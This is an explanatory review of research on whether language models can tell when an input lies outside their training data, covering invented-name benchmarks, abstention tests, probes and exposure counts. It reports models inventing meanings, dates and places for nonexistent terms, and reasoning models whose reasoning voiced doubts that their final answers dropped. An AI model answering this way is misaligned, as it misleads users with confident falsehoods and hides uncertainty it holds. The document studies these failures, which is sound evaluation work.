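# Can language models recognise when an input lies outside their training experience?

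## What does it mean for an input to lie outside a model's training experience?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing, and its answers are most reliable on topics that appear often in that collection. But people also ask about obscure people, private documents and last week's news. A model can reply fluently about something absent from its training data, and readers cannot tell from the fluency that the reply has no basis. Researchers therefore study whether a model can detect that an input is unfamiliar, whether its replies indicate this, and whether an outside check would detect unfamiliar inputs more reliably.

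A model's training experience is all the data its developers trained it on, both the original body of text and all later tuning examples. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those in a stated reference set. That set may be the whole training experience, but researchers often choose a much narrower one.

### How developers train a language model

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, it receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, its stored numbers, to make the actual next token more probable. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern as broad pretraining followed by adaptation to particular uses.

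Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a detailed example because the institute released the data for every training stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens focused on code, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and another 50 or 100 billion to help the models handle longer documents. Finally, post-training used example replies to imitate, pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good output. A name missing from the pretraining text may still appear in any of these later stages.

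Developers stop collecting training data at a cut-off date, some time before they release the model. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on new biomedical studies, lists the dates developers publish for other models: 30 April 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, and September 2025 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B.

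A model's weights stay fixed while it answers, but each layer of the network computes new numbers, called activations, for each input. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) examines models including Llama 3.1 8B, in which each of the 32 layers passes on 4,096 numbers for every token. A familiarity signal is any quantity in these activations that differs between things that appeared often in the model's training data and things that appeared rarely or never.

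### Four senses of "outside"

An input can lie outside a model's training experience in four ways: its exact text was absent from the training data, the thing it names was absent or rare in the data, its field or kind of task was absent, or it concerns an event after the training cut-off.

An input can lie outside a model's training experience because its exact text was not in the training data. This is the most common case and usually the least worrying. Most sentences in a new email have never appeared anywhere, though all their words are ordinary. Whether the exact text was in the training data matters mainly for copyright, privacy and judging whether a model had already seen a test.

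Names are different because a model can have more or less exposure to them, where exposure is the number of times a name or text occurs in the training data. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested several models on a bank of thinly documented facts. The models did not know 67 to 93% of these facts, depending on the model and the language. Their gaps largely overlapped. For any two model families, 75 to 91% of the facts unknown to at least one were unknown to both. Thin coverage in public text would explain this overlap better than any one developer's choices.

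In the third sense, an input lies outside a model's training experience because the activity is new, even though every word and name may be familiar. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, argues that a language model can face a shift in the goals, the interaction protocol or the hidden assumptions. For example, a model trained on many chess games and auctions may never have seen a game in which players bid for moves.

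Inputs that depend on events after a model's training cut-off can be the hardest to spot from their wording. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, tested Llama 3.1 70B and put its cut-off at about October 2023. They asked it whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers called for intervention. Nothing in the question looked new, but the European Union had made that figure its biological limit in February 2024. The model answered from older American standards, which allow more lead, and gave no sign of doubt.

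### Novelty, ignorance and difficulty

Whether an input is novel depends on how it relates to the training data. Novelty is easy to confuse with ignorance, which is not having the answer, and with difficulty, which is a property of the task, because the three often occur together. The sum 48,317 + 26,945 is easy even though it may appear nowhere in the training data. Whether life exists on other planets is a familiar question, but nobody knows the answer.

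A question can be unanswerable and still resemble a model's training data. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), a well-known test, collected 1,032 questions that three annotators unanimously judged unanswerable. The questions came from public websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks, the kind of material common in training corpora. A model could therefore decline to answer all of them and still be unable to recognise an unfamiliar name.

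A model can also fail to answer a question about something in its training data. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, identifies a category of knowledge that a model produces only under certain prompts, so one failed answer does not prove that the fact was missing from the data. The survey does not define "unknown unknowns", saying that researchers have hardly explored them. These are gaps that a model gives no sign of, and a warning would be most useful for them.

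A model's confidence in its answer is a poor measure of how familiar the input is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this case with image classifiers. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an airplane "dog" with high confidence if the airplane happens to have the features that distinguish dogs from cats. The same network may have low confidence in its label for an ambiguous picture of a cat, even though it was trained on cats. Language models choose among far more than two labels, so the example does not carry over directly, but uncertainty about their answers is also different from unfamiliarity of the input.

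A model that notices something odd about an input won't necessarily handle it well. Suresh and colleagues put typing errors into 5% of the words in the questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 91.26% to 86.45%, even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the errors.

### Why the boundary is blurred

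For a model trained on much of the web, few inputs are entirely new. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) measured what share of the seven-word sequences in texts held out of the Pile, a public training corpus, also appeared in the corpus. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia articles, 39.3% for scientific preprints and 41.0% for biomedical papers.

Deleting every exact copy of a text from the training data does not necessarily put it outside a model's training experience. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model and collected 50-token sequences that it could finish word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. Some of the completed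 sequences were still in the data as near-duplicates or shorter fragments, and others were patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them. When the researchers deleted partial matches too, about 1% of the sequences could still be completed. They conclude that no single length of matching sequence captures what people mean by "in the training data".

The boundary in time is also blurred. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's effective cut-off for a given resource can differ greatly from the reported one, because recent web crawls contain many old pages and deduplication is imperfect. Pęzik and colleagues asked many models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which the answers suddenly got worse. Claude Sonnet 4's average score dropped twice, from 1.25 out of 2 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024.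 Its declared cut-off, January 2025, matches only the second drop.

The phrase "out-of-distribution" (OOD) means little without a stated reference set. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, note that web-scale training has blurred the old definition of an OOD input as one unlike the training data. Their reference set is the requests that a particular AI agent is meant to handle. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, use labelled datasets. If the reference set contains requests to transfer money, a question about an account balance is "near-OOD" because it belongs to the same domain but a different class. If the set contains film-review sentences sorted by sentiment, a question about the first American in space is "far-OOD". Neither question would be new to a web-trained model, so detecting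 that they fall outside the dataset is no evidence that a detector can recognise inputs outside the model's training experience.

Suresh and colleagues instead restricted the training data so that its limits were clear. They trained a model from scratch on simple synthetic stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, so a misspelt word was almost certainly unfamiliar to it. However, the model has only 25 million parameters, which makes it very different from any in public use.

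### Three sources of warning

A warning can come from the model's own words, from a classifier that reads its activations, or from a separate score on the input.

Self-report is what the model says, in words or as a rating, about whether it knows or has met something. The most useful form is abstention, because any user can read it. The model declines to answer or says that it does not know. But training also shapes these statements, so they may follow a learned habit. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, xAI's Grok-4 gave its cut-off as November 2023, a year earlier than both the date xAI declares and the point at which the model's answers worsened. Developers also place instructions before the conversation, in a system prompt. Simon Willison, who blogs about language models, quoted a passage from Claude Opus 5's system prompt that describes events after the model's cut-off. A true statement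 about a recent event may therefore come from the system prompt rather than from training.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They record the activations for items labelled "familiar" or "unfamiliar" and fit a rule, often just a weighted sum of the activations, that separates the two groups. They then test the rule on new items. A probe can classify an input before the model has written a word. However, it requires access to the model's internals, and it will use any difference between the two groups, even one unrelated to familiarity. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it when it answers.

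An external detector is a scoring rule, separate from the model's answer, that marks an input as unlike a reference set. It may use the probability the model assigns to the text, or the distance between the input's activations and those of reference examples. Some detectors read the same activations as probes, but they typically need examples only of familiar inputs. This helps because nobody can collect samples of everything unfamiliar, but it makes the results depend on the choice of reference set. A reader answered the forum post *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution given only model weights* with a list of six papers, and the post's author complained that their methods all either required such a dataset or merely amounted to the observation that classifiers are less confident on strange inputs.

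### How to establish what a model has not met

Testing any of these warnings requires some items known to be in the training data and others known to be outside it. The most direct way to identify them is to search the training data. The search engine described in *Infini-gram* (2024) does this with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the program can count them by finding where the block starts and ends. On a corpus of more than a trillion tokens, this takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text and made 46 terabytes searchable.

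To judge whether a whole passage is unseen, researchers count how many of its fragments appear in the training data. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) split each candidate text into 13-grams, or runs of 13 consecutive tokens. They accepted the text as unseen only if fewer than 20% of these runs occurred in the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. No candidate passed in two domains, scientific preprints and a collection of mathematical proofs and code.

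Text search matches wording rather than meaning. Xu and colleagues' tool requires an exact match, including capitalisation, so it misses paraphrases and variant spellings. It can also return false matches, such as the test question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which appeared in an unrelated piece of dialogue. A larger limitation is that few developers publish their training data. Olmo, Marin and Apertus are fully open, but the most widely used models are not, so researchers can only infer from a public crawl what their data might have contained.

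Researchers can also use fabricated entities, which are made-up names, of towns or drugs for instance, that a search has failed to find in a large body of text. This works reasonably well even for closed models, since a name that nobody has used is unlikely to be in anyone's data. But invented names may look invented, so a probe could appear to detect unfamiliarity when it has only learned the style of the names. Shi and colleagues checked for the same problem in whole texts with a "blind" classifier, which saw the words of each text but had no access to the model. It did no better than chance, so the wording alone did not reveal the answer. Lists of fabricated names need a similar check. They can also go out of date, because a published list may enter the training data of later models.

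Events after a model's training cut-off can serve as unfamiliar inputs without anyone having to invent them, provided that they were unpredictable. Pęzik and colleagues discarded most of some 8,400 candidate questions, including one that asked for the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, which is the same every year. This approach also depends on knowing the true cut-off. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes stated dates as a guideline, because some cover only pretraining and later tuning data can leak newer facts. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 said it had no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When a system prompt gave its cut-off as November, it answered with the correct date, 15 November. The researchers add that it could have guessed, since the press had discussed a visit in October.

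A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cut-off, as long as no later system prompt adds news. *BioStudyBench* used only papers that first appeared after June 2026, the latest cut-off among its models, and excluded 95 candidates that had earlier preprints. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after some date does not achieve the same thing, because later knowledge still affects its answers. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) asked a model trained on old texts about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. It pointed out that silence about events after 1913 means something only if the model can recall earlier events, so checking that recall is a widely applicable control.

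### Scoring a warning: AUROC

Most of the research reports one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), sometimes shortened to AUC. For a score that should be higher on familiar items, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar item scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

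Suppose three familiar items score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.2. Matching each familiar item with each unfamiliar one gives six pairs. The familiar item scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Scores on this scale vary widely depending on what "outside" means. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, a linear probe scored 0.89 to 0.95 at separating facts the models knew from facts they did not. Shi and colleagues tried 18 methods of inferring whether an exact text had been in the training data, and the best averaged 0.68. When they let the seen and unseen texts differ in other ways, scores changed by as much as 0.42, so a careless choice of test items can greatly distort the results.

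AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and does not determine the threshold, the score below which the system raises a warning. In the example above, a system with a threshold of 0.75 flags both unfamiliar items but also raises a false alarm on the familiar item at 0.4. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 removes the false alarm, but the system then misses the unfamiliar item at 0.7. Which threshold is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how often unfamiliar inputs arrive.

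Two detectors with nearly equal AUROC can also behave differently once a threshold is set. In Liu and colleagues' banking test, the same scoring method reached an AUROC of 0.896 with Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 0.905 with the 13-billion-parameter version. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the requests that belonged to the reference set, the method accepted 57% of the requests that did not belong when it used the smaller model, and 41% when it used the larger one.

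## Do models admit ignorance of things that do not exist?

The most direct test of self-report is to ask a model about an invented name. The model should reply that it does not recognise it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) was an early test of whether models admit ignorance, but it used unanswerable questions rather than invented names.

An abstention does not prove that the model recognised the name as new. Some models abstain often, whatever the question, and a model may also abstain because a made-up name looks malformed. Researchers can test both explanations by asking the same questions about real things. Questions about common things show how cautious the model is in general. Rare things often have strange names too, so if the model answers questions about them, strangeness alone cannot explain why it abstains on invented ones.

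### Building names that do not exist

Jung and Gonen (2026) made up 62,411 names and tested 23 models on them in *PhantomBench*. The names are either terms (technical expressions from medicine, science and law) or entities (names of particular events, places and works).

The researchers invented terms by replacing half the words in real ones. A replacement could be another real word from the same source or a blend of two words. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", where "entermolecule" blends "enteric" and "macromolecule". They invented entities by splitting real names into common patterns and rarer, more specific words, then recombining the pieces. For example, they combined the pattern "Battle for" with the word "Wagner" to make "Battle for Wagner".

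To filter out combinations that do exist, the researchers searched for all 109,573 candidates in Dolma, a public corpus of more than 2.6 trillion tokens, and discarded the 28.3% that appeared at least once. They then removed some of the most repetitive entities, which left 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities.

Absence from Dolma is good evidence that a name is invented, but not proof. A model with access to web search judged that 4.6% of a sample of 2,260 names exist. In another check, 6.9% of the sample had a close variant in Dolma, such as a different spelling. Leaving out either group barely changed the results.

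For each name, *PhantomBench* asked models whether the thing existed, what it meant, when it appeared or took place, and where. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply was an abstention, counting any reply that expressed doubt, asked for more context or suggested that the user had meant something else. On a sample of 120 replies, it agreed with four human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. The hallucination rate in *PhantomBench* is the share of replies that were not abstentions.

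### Asking whether a thing exists and asking what it means

Jung and Gonen put the full set of names to six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The average hallucination rate was 16.2% when the models were asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% when they were asked what it meant. Averaging the published figures for the same six models gives 22.0% for dates and 28.7% for places.

Asking what something means presupposes that it exists. Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to fabricate information when the user takes existence for granted. Their figures support this clearly for meanings and less clearly for dates. Gemma 3 12B pulls the averages up, with a hallucination rate of 73.3% across all four types of question. The other five models average 10.2% on existence, 22.8% on meanings, 11.1% on dates and 17.7% on places. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated more often when asked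 directly about existence (10.0%) than when asked about dates (1.4%) or places (4.0%).

Apart from presupposition, questions about meaning may also be harder because a model can work out a sensible meaning from the parts of a term. For example, the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" combines the name of a real drug with the word for inflammation of the skin. The judge counts a meaning worked out this way as an abstention only if the model makes clear that it is guessing. A model can't work out a date from a term's parts. Rates were also higher for questions about a term's etymology, its uses and its relation to other concepts, which leave more room for a plausible answer than questions about dates or places do.

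A low hallucination rate on questions about whether something exists is easier to achieve than it looks. Asking the question suggests that the thing might not exist, and a model that always answered "no" would have a rate of 0%.

### Newer, larger and specialised models

Jung and Gonen tested more models on a smaller set of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities. The table gives hallucination rates on the terms, in per cent.

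| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 69 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 40 | 22 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 | 37 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6 | 42 | 14 | 27 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 4 | 55 | 55 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9 | 67 | 43 | 59 |

The contrast is greatest for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons at length before it replies. At its low effort setting, it accepted only 4% of the invented terms as real when asked directly, but answered 73% of the questions about where they came from. If its denials reflect real recognition, that recognition usually doesn't stop it from answering a question that assumes the term is real.

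More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS 20B, but its results at the two effort settings are hard to compare. At medium effort, its rate on the place questions fell from 73% to 44%. That rate covers only finished answers, and the model often ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. At medium effort, it gave a final answer to only 25% of the place questions.

Google's Gemini models did not improve steadily. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest of the four that Jung and Gonen tested, supplied meanings, dates and places for invented terms and entities more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash did. Larger models were not always better either. In the Qwen 3 family, the rates of such answers generally fell as the models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose again at 32 billion. Llama 3.3 70B explained the meaning of 51% of the invented terms, about twice the rate of Llama 3.1 8B.

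Specialised training had mixed effects. On invented medical terms, the average rate was 47% for MedGemma 4B, compared with 90% for the general-purpose Gemma 3 4B. But the rate was higher for the medical model BioMistral 7B (76%) than for the general-purpose Mistral 7B (67%). On invented legal terms, the legal model SaulLM 7B reached 90% and Mistral 7B 64%. Some specialist models may learn to write fluently in the style of a field without learning which of its terms exist.

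Even an abstention can contain false information. Jung and Gonen examined 64 abstentions by hand and found specific factual claims about related things in 23 of them. In 11 of those 23, some of these claims were wrong or made up. Asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that there did not appear to be a well-documented event of that name. It then described a train derailment that had supposedly grounded a Delta flight in Atlanta in 2017.

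Many consumer chatbots now search the web before they answer. Jung and Gonen noticed that this often helps the chatbots abstain, probably because the search finds nothing. The signal to abstain then comes from the search results rather than from anything the model learned in training, and it is unavailable where privacy or security rules out a web search.

### Recognition, caution or odd wording?

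To find out whether models were abstaining selectively, Jung and Gonen also asked eight of them about real concepts. Some were common, appearing at least 500 times in Dolma, and others were rare, appearing no more than 15 times.

Many of the models abstained much more often on invented concepts than on common ones, so general caution cannot fully explain the abstentions. It does seem to explain some of them, because the models with the best records on invented names, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more often on real ones. A ranking based on invented names alone therefore overrates models that abstain often regardless of the question.

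Not every abstention on a common concept is a mistake. In many of these replies, the model assumed the concept existed but declined to give a date or place. This is often reasonable because a common disease, for example, may have no single place of discovery.

Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type. Rates on invented concepts correlated more strongly with rates on rare concepts (0.78) than with rates on common ones (0.31). If general caution alone explained the first correlation, the second should have been high too. But the first correlation does not show that models abstained equally often on invented and rare concepts. It could be strong even if a model abstained on 80% of invented concepts and 40% of rare ones.

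Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts. The researchers sorted the abstentions into five kinds, including admitting ignorance, suggesting a typing error and asking for context. They measured how much the mix of kinds differed between two sets of concepts, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). For the median model, the difference was 0.09 between invented and rare concepts, and 0.43 between invented and common ones.

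OLMo-7B is the most informative of the eight models because its developers pretrained it on the same version of Dolma, so a name missing from Dolma was also missing from its pretraining text. For OLMo-7B, the difference was 0.05 between invented and rare concepts and 0.30 between invented and common ones.

These results suggest that models often abstain because a name is unfamiliar, rather than because they know that the thing does not exist. A model that doesn't recognise the name of a disease can therefore honestly say so, whether the disease is invented or rare. If it says instead that the disease does not exist, it will be wrong about a rare disease and could mislead a patient who has it.

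Odd wording is harder to rule out. Two fluent English speakers rated a sample of names without knowing which were real. They rated the invented terms as plausible and specific as rare real ones, but the invented entities as significantly less specific than rare real ones. The sample included only 10 rare terms and 12 rare entities, and the raters hardly agreed on which terms were plausible, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference. Some of the invented entities, such as "triathlon at the Shooting Championships" and "Hama Battle of Fort", look wrong at a glance.

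The models that Jung and Gonen compared hallucinated more often about invented names that a language model rated as more probable, and about those that closely resembled the real names they were based on. Both correlations were weak, at about 0.2, but were in the same direction for all seven models.

Models may find it easier to reject a new string of letters than a new combination of familiar words. When asked what invented diseases such as "hemophilia lymphoma" meant, the six core models had an average hallucination rate of 47%. The average was 22% for another set of invented medical names, which included "Airsicol" and "Clutterine", and all six models had lower rates on this set.

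### Admitting ignorance of real facts

Most of what a model does not know is real but obscure. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on such facts with 6,000 expert-level questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models had no web access and, unlike in *PhantomBench*, were told that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer.

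A grading model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers, who work at the testing company Artificial Analysis, calculate two main figures:

- Score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions
- Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The second figure has the same name as the rate in *PhantomBench*, but it leaves out correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

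Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 2. Its score is 82 and its hallucination rate is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%. A second model gives 20 correct answers, 8 incorrect and 2 partly correct ones, and abstains 70 times. Its score is 12 and its hallucination rate is 8 ÷ 80, or 10%. The second model knows far less than the first but is much better at admitting what it does not know. Users of both models would see the same number of wrong answers.

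In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by abstaining on every question. The other 33 gave more incorrect answers than correct ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate, with 39% of answers correct, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%.

Scores were much higher a year later. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the test, described in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The two versions use different questions, so their results are not directly comparable. But easier questions cannot explain the improvement, because the company had removed questions that were too easy for current models, which lowered most scores.

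The new results also show that knowledge and willingness to admit ignorance are separate. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, 68%, but its score was 46, which means that about 22% of its answers were incorrect. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining 32% that it answered incorrectly, was about 69%. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the published figures imply that about 59% of answers were correct and only 5% were incorrect.

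Progress between these two dates was uneven. In June 2026, arrowtsx's blog post *Bigger models are not the way* quoted hallucination rates from Artificial Analysis that ranged from 28% for GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 86%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* later reported that Claude Opus 5's rate was 50%, 14 points higher than its predecessor's, because the model answered more often when it was uncertain.

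Newer models have since taken the lead in accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Claude Fable 5.1 shows that a model can lead in accuracy and still fail to admit ignorance when it should.

*AA-Omniscience* cannot show directly whether a model is too cautious, because nobody knows whether a model that abstained would have answered correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon gave fewer correct answers than Claude Fable 5.1, perhaps because it knew less or because it withheld some correct answers. The test also measures ignorance rather than novelty, since its questions come from published sources that may be in the training data.

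### Does reasoning make models less willing to abstain?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Only a few of these questions involve unfamiliar things. One dataset includes invented species, and another includes news questions whose answers changed after the models' training. Many of the other questions leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight when its owner asks how much medicine to give it.

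The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were tuned from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less often when they should have. They did worse even on mathematics, the kind of task that reasoning training targets. Given a problem with a missing fact, they often invented the fact and solved the problem. The researchers suggest that rewarding correct answers during training favours definite replies.

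The reasoning text often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models recognised that a problem was unsolvable but did not say so. Reading the reasoning is not a simple remedy, because when Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in it as abstentions, they got more false alarms, especially from s1.1, whose training encourages it to keep questioning itself.

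Later evidence is mixed. DeepSeek-R1 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both had high hallucination rates in *PhantomBench*, but Jung and Gonen did not test non-reasoning versions of either, so they could not isolate the effect of reasoning training. Gemini 4 Argon hallucinated at a rate of 4% on its high setting, so a current model can abstain reliably even when it is set to work hard on its answers. The drop of 24% is best read as a finding about two models from early 2025.

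When models abstained in *AbstentionBench*, they were usually right to do so, and excessive caution was not a major problem. A system prompt describing when to abstain made them abstain more often, without adding many unnecessary abstentions.

### Nonsense is a different test

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench consists of 100 questions that use real terminology but make no sense. Three models judge whether each reply clearly rejects the question. In results from early 2026 published by Arena, the share of clear rejections ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

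A high score on BullshitBench is weak evidence that a model can recognise when a name was absent from its training data. A model can spot nonsense from what the words mean, even when every word is familiar, and still accept an invented term that makes sense. The benchmark does test this a little, since Steel.dev lists plausible but non-existent frameworks among the 13 techniques behind the questions.

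The scoring also rewards a particular style of reply. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2* examined 8,000 replies and found that a model could identify the problem and still receive no credit. All three judges gave zero to a Gemini 2.0 Flash reply that noted "Fiduciary Intensity" was not a standard legal term but then offered a way to measure it. A search found similar explicit phrases in about 6% of the replies in the lowest category.

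Marking such replies harshly seems reasonable, because a user who receives a method for measuring an invented quantity may come away believing the quantity is real. But BullshitBench contains no sensible questions, so a model that rejected every question would get full marks.

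## Does a model's sense of familiarity match what was in its training data?

Models often abstain in similar ways when asked about invented and rare names, but this shows only roughly how closely their behaviour follows their training data. When a model's training text is public, researchers can count every mention of a name or every copy of a sentence and compare the count with the model's behaviour. The counts match behaviour fairly well for names but only very weakly for single sentences.

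### Counting names and asking how popular they are

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, works of art and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's training text. They drew the entities from Wikidata, a public database, and used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States, which would have matched every use of the pronoun. For each of the five types, they kept the 200 sampled entities with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most.

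The researchers then asked two models trained on this text, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B, how popular the entities were. In one prompt, they asked for a score from 0 to 1,000. In another, they named two entities and asked which was more popular. They ranked the entities from these choices using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity a strength *s* and sets the probability that A is chosen over B at *s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

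The table shows how well each ranking matched the number of mentions. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The figures are averages over the five types, with Wikipedia page views included for comparison.

| Entities | 7B, score | 7B, pairs | 32B, score | 32B, pairs | Page views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.614 | 0.737 | 0.753 | 0.795 | 0.755 |
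| Rare only | 0.235 | 0.283 | 0.243 | 0.308 | 0.101 |
| Popular only | 0.302 | 0.450 | 0.358 | 0.509 | 0.408 |

The 32B model's correlations of 0.753 and 0.795 are high largely because the sample included only very popular and very rare entities. A ranking that put all the popular names above all the rare ones, and was otherwise random, would already reach 0.75. Among rare entities alone, the correlations were 0.243 and 0.308, though some of this drop is expected because the counts vary less within a group. The correlations also depended on the type of entity. Those based on the 32B model's pairwise choices were 0.481 for rare products but only 0.137 for rare people.

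The test is only indirect evidence about self-report, because it had the model rate each name's popularity, not report whether the name appeared in its training data. A model could use what it has learned about capital cities in general to infer that a particular one is well known. It could also give an obscure name a low score and still confidently describe it when asked what it means.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that exposure shapes these judgments more than real-world popularity does. Their best evidence comes from rare entities, for which the models' rankings followed the number of mentions more closely than page views did. But the correlations they report compare the models' rankings and page views with exposure, not with each other. To separate the two explanations properly, they would also need to show how closely the models' rankings follow page views.

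### How frequency affects a model's internals

Frequency also affects how a model represents facts internally. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 24 kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city or a person's mother. For each kind, they tried to replace much of the model's computation with one simple formula:

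o = W × s + b

Here *s* stands for the model's activations for the subject, such as Miles Davis, and *o* for the activations from which it predicts the object, "trumpet". The researchers estimated W and b from eight facts of the same kind. They then tested the formula by editing the activations with it, for instance to make the model predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar.

The success rate of these edits had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subjects and objects appeared together in the training text. It averaged above 90% for kinds of fact whose subject-object pairs appeared together at least about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (another open model) and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this held even early in training if the pairs had already appeared often enough.

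A model can know a fact without representing it in this simple way. Stars and their constellations appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given five examples to follow, but only 44% of the edits worked.

Merullo and colleagues also used measurements of the formula's quality to estimate how often a term had appeared in the training text. They fitted this estimator on OLMo-7B and applied it to GPT-J, which had different training data. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count for 65% of terms. The figure was 42% for an estimator that used only the model's accuracy and the probability of the right answer, and 31% for guessing the average.

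Individual estimates could be far off. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the researchers estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's. A model's internals still hold some information about frequency that its answer probabilities don't reflect, but the researchers needed a list of known facts and a separate calculation to extract it. The experiment does not show that the model itself can use this information to report what was in its training data.

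### Judging exposure from the loss

For an exact text, the usual approach is membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether the text was in its training data. Texts that were in the data are called members. The simplest test uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the text:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

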